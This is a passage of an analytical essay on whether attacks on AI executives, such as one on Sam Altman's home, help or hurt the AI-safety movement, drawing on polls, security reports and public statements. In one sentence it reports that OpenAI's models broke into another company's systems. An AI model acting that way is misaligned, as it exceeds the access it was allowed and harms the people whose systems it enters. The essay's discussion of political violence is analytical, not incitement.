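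The Prospect also found a 2025 interview in which one of Anthropic's security managers described a protest in a city that an executive was visiting. The organisers had brought the protest forward, and Samdesk, a firm that detects risks for companies, gave Anthropic about an hour's warning. Anthropic's security team took the executive to the hotel by another route and in through a service entrance.

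The manager said this had happened "last year", which in 2025 would mean 2024. Anthropic was therefore watching for protests well before the attack on Altman's home, and probably before the Kirchner episode too. Avoiding a crowd is fairly ordinary security work, and much less intrusive than keeping files on people. The Prospect discusses both as "pre-crime". That is the magazine's own word, although another member of Anthropic's security staff did say the company wanted to become "proactive and predictive".

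Anthropic reported a user to the police after he told Claude that he had Amodei "in his sights", but accounts disagree on the year. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* dates the threat to 14 August 2026 and the report to five days later, while Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* puts the report in the previous year. Anthropic declined to show officers the full messages, citing its own policy, and the police didn't arrest the user.

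In that coverage, law professor Eric Goldman makes a point that supports the backfire prediction. A company that fails to report a threat may be liable if someone carries it out, so it has reason to report too many people, especially as it becomes more hated. One real attack could therefore bring police attention to people who would never hurt anyone. This is plausible, and it would affect angry customers as well as activists.

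Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has urged the Trump administration to classify AI as critical infrastructure, alongside water and electricity. The Prospect also warns that companies could then get their opponents labelled as extremists. Campaigners therefore have reason to watch the proposal, but the article attributes Anthropic's interest in monitoring to a renewed focus on national security and doesn't link it to the attack.

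### What the polls can show

No pollster asked the same question about AI regulation just before and just after 10 April, which would have given the most useful comparison. The comparison has to use surveys taken many months apart instead.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) that 80% of American adults already wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. An attack can't raise support much above that level. It could still affect how much people care, since a voter who favours a rule in a survey may never think about it at an election.

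General worry about AI seems to have changed little. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in 2023, and 50% in June 2025. In September 2026, Krištopaitytė reported that 52% of Americans worry about AI. The questions may have differed. The Hugging Face incident also came between the last two figures, so it and the attack could have moved opinion in opposite directions.

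Polls could also miss small effects. If two polls each ask 1,000 people a question on which opinion is evenly split, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the results differ by more than about 4 points. Polls of that size would detect a 12-point fall, like the one after the Barcelona riots, but couldn't reliably distinguish a 2-point fall from chance, although a fall that small could matter in a close vote.

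#### Is violence against executives becoming acceptable?

Zvi claims that much of the public no longer clearly opposes political violence. The best-known evidence for this is a poll taken after a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Emerson College Polling found that 68% of American voters called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% called them acceptable. Among voters under 30, 40% called them unacceptable and 41% acceptable. Zvi's claim is therefore fair for young adults but too pessimistic for the public as a whole.

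A survey about Elon Musk found more tolerance for violence. In April 2025 the Network Contagion Research Institute reported that 31% of respondents thought murdering him would be at least somewhat justified. Musk was also a senior figure in the Trump administration by then, so the answers may reflect party politics more than views about technology.

Such figures are probably too high. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* that vague questions inflate them, as do inattentive respondents, who sometimes approve of murder by clicking at random. Both polls also predate the attack on Altman's home, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. But they make the cheering on Instagram less surprising, because if millions of people find such a killing acceptable, a few hundred of them can easily fill a comment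 section, whatever everyone else thinks.

The polls also bear on the backfire reply, because nablatheta's explanation of why terrorism fails relies on people finding it wrong and punishing it. If that reaction is weaker among the young, an attack might lose the movement less support among them than the experiments suggest. But people who enjoy seeing a billionaire attacked don't necessarily want a treaty on superintelligence, and their approval of the attacker does little for the movement unless it leads them to support such a treaty.

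### The calls for a slowdown

Within half a year after a man who wrote about extinction attacked Altman's home, some of the people most at risk from such attacks were repeating part of his message. Altman spoke in July of a need to slow AI down, employees published their statement the same month, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September. A simple theory of stigma would predict the opposite, that respectable people would avoid sounding like the attacker.

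One explanation is that the stigma attached to campaigners but not to their arguments. An executive can say that AI is moving too fast without reminding anyone of a protest group. The evidence is modest. Stop AI lost momentum after the Kirchner episode, and Anthropic lists activism next to terrorism while its chief executive argues for slowing down. If the pattern is real, an attack would do more harm to uninvolved groups such as PauseAI than to the idea of regulating AI.

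Concerns about AI itself explain most of the calls for a slowdown better than the attack on Altman's house does, though the timing doesn't rule out that the attack contributed. The employees wrote about AI systems that might improve themselves faster than people could manage, and in July OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Those would be reasons to slow down even without the attack. Altman did call the fear of AI justified within a day or so of the attack, but he also asked people to calm down and didn't propose a slowdown then.

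The stigma could also have been real but outweighed. If nobody had attacked Altman's home, perhaps 2,000 employees would have signed, or fewer of the signers would have stayed anonymous, but nobody can test either possibility.

### How much so few cases can show

Suppose each attack has the same chance *p* of causing some particular harm, such as making a company shut out its evaluators. If the attacks are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass without that harm is

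$$(1 - p)^n$$

Suppose each attack has a probability *p* of reducing evaluators' access. Even if *p* is 90%, there is a 10% chance that a single attack won't reduce it. The access evaluators gained after April is therefore only weak evidence that the next attack wouldn't reduce it. It would take about ten attacks without this harm to make a *p* of 25% look unlikely, and it would be unacceptable to want more attacks for the sake of that evidence.

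The cases are more useful for refuting strong claims than for measuring effects. The claim that any attack would make companies cut off safety researchers was wrong, as was the expectation that an attack would stop work at OpenAI. The cases also show that some of the proposed mechanisms exist. Critics do use an attacker's beliefs against people who share them, and a threat can push a planned argument out of the news. The size of these effects is hard to determine because the attack was one event in a year full of other news about AI.

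The two episodes are also limited as evidence because neither injured anyone at an AI company. Most people had probably forgotten the burned gate by the time of the Hugging Face incident, whereas a murder would stay in the news through a trial and an anniversary. The experiments and the historical record are therefore better guides to the effects of a serious attack than the mild aftermath of this one.

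### Do the taunts show whom violence helps?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky also treats AI enthusiasts' taunts about the movement's restraint as evidence that violence would backfire. People rarely urge their opponents to do something that would help them win. So if these enthusiasts want the movement to turn violent, they presumably expect violence to help their own side.

The argument's one real strength is that it relies on what the movement's opponents seem to want. A would-be attacker may distrust leaders of the movement who tell him violence would fail, because they have reputations to protect and may simply be squeamish. Opponents have no such reason to hold him back, so their apparent wishes are independent evidence of whether violence would fail.

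Its weakness is that most taunts probably aren't requests. A critic who asks why nobody is bombing data centres usually means that the fear isn't sincere. He could make the same point by asking why someone who expects extinction still pays into a pension, and nobody would conclude from that question that emptying pension funds would help AI companies. The taunt is therefore weak evidence of what the critic thinks violence would achieve.

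The taunts should change someone's mind only to the extent that they are more likely when the taunters expect to benefit. In an invented example, someone starts out 80% sure that violence would help the enthusiasts, or odds of 4 to 1. If taunts are 1.5 times as likely when that is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%. If critics would taunt just as often either way, he should stay at 80%. The taunters could also be wrong about what helps them, which weakens the evidence further.

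The attack in April allowed a partial check of Yudkowsky's argument. Commentators who disliked the movement used the attack, and The Dossier built a whole article on it. This is roughly what one would expect if he were right, and it is better evidence than the taunts because it shows how opponents responded to an actual attack.

Violence may help the people who argue for faster AI and still hurt the people who build it, and Yudkowsky's argument holds only for the first group. An anonymous enthusiast can dare people to be violent at no risk to himself, while Altman had a fire at his gate and a child to protect. His plea for "fewer explosions in fewer homes" suggests he didn't think the attack had helped him.
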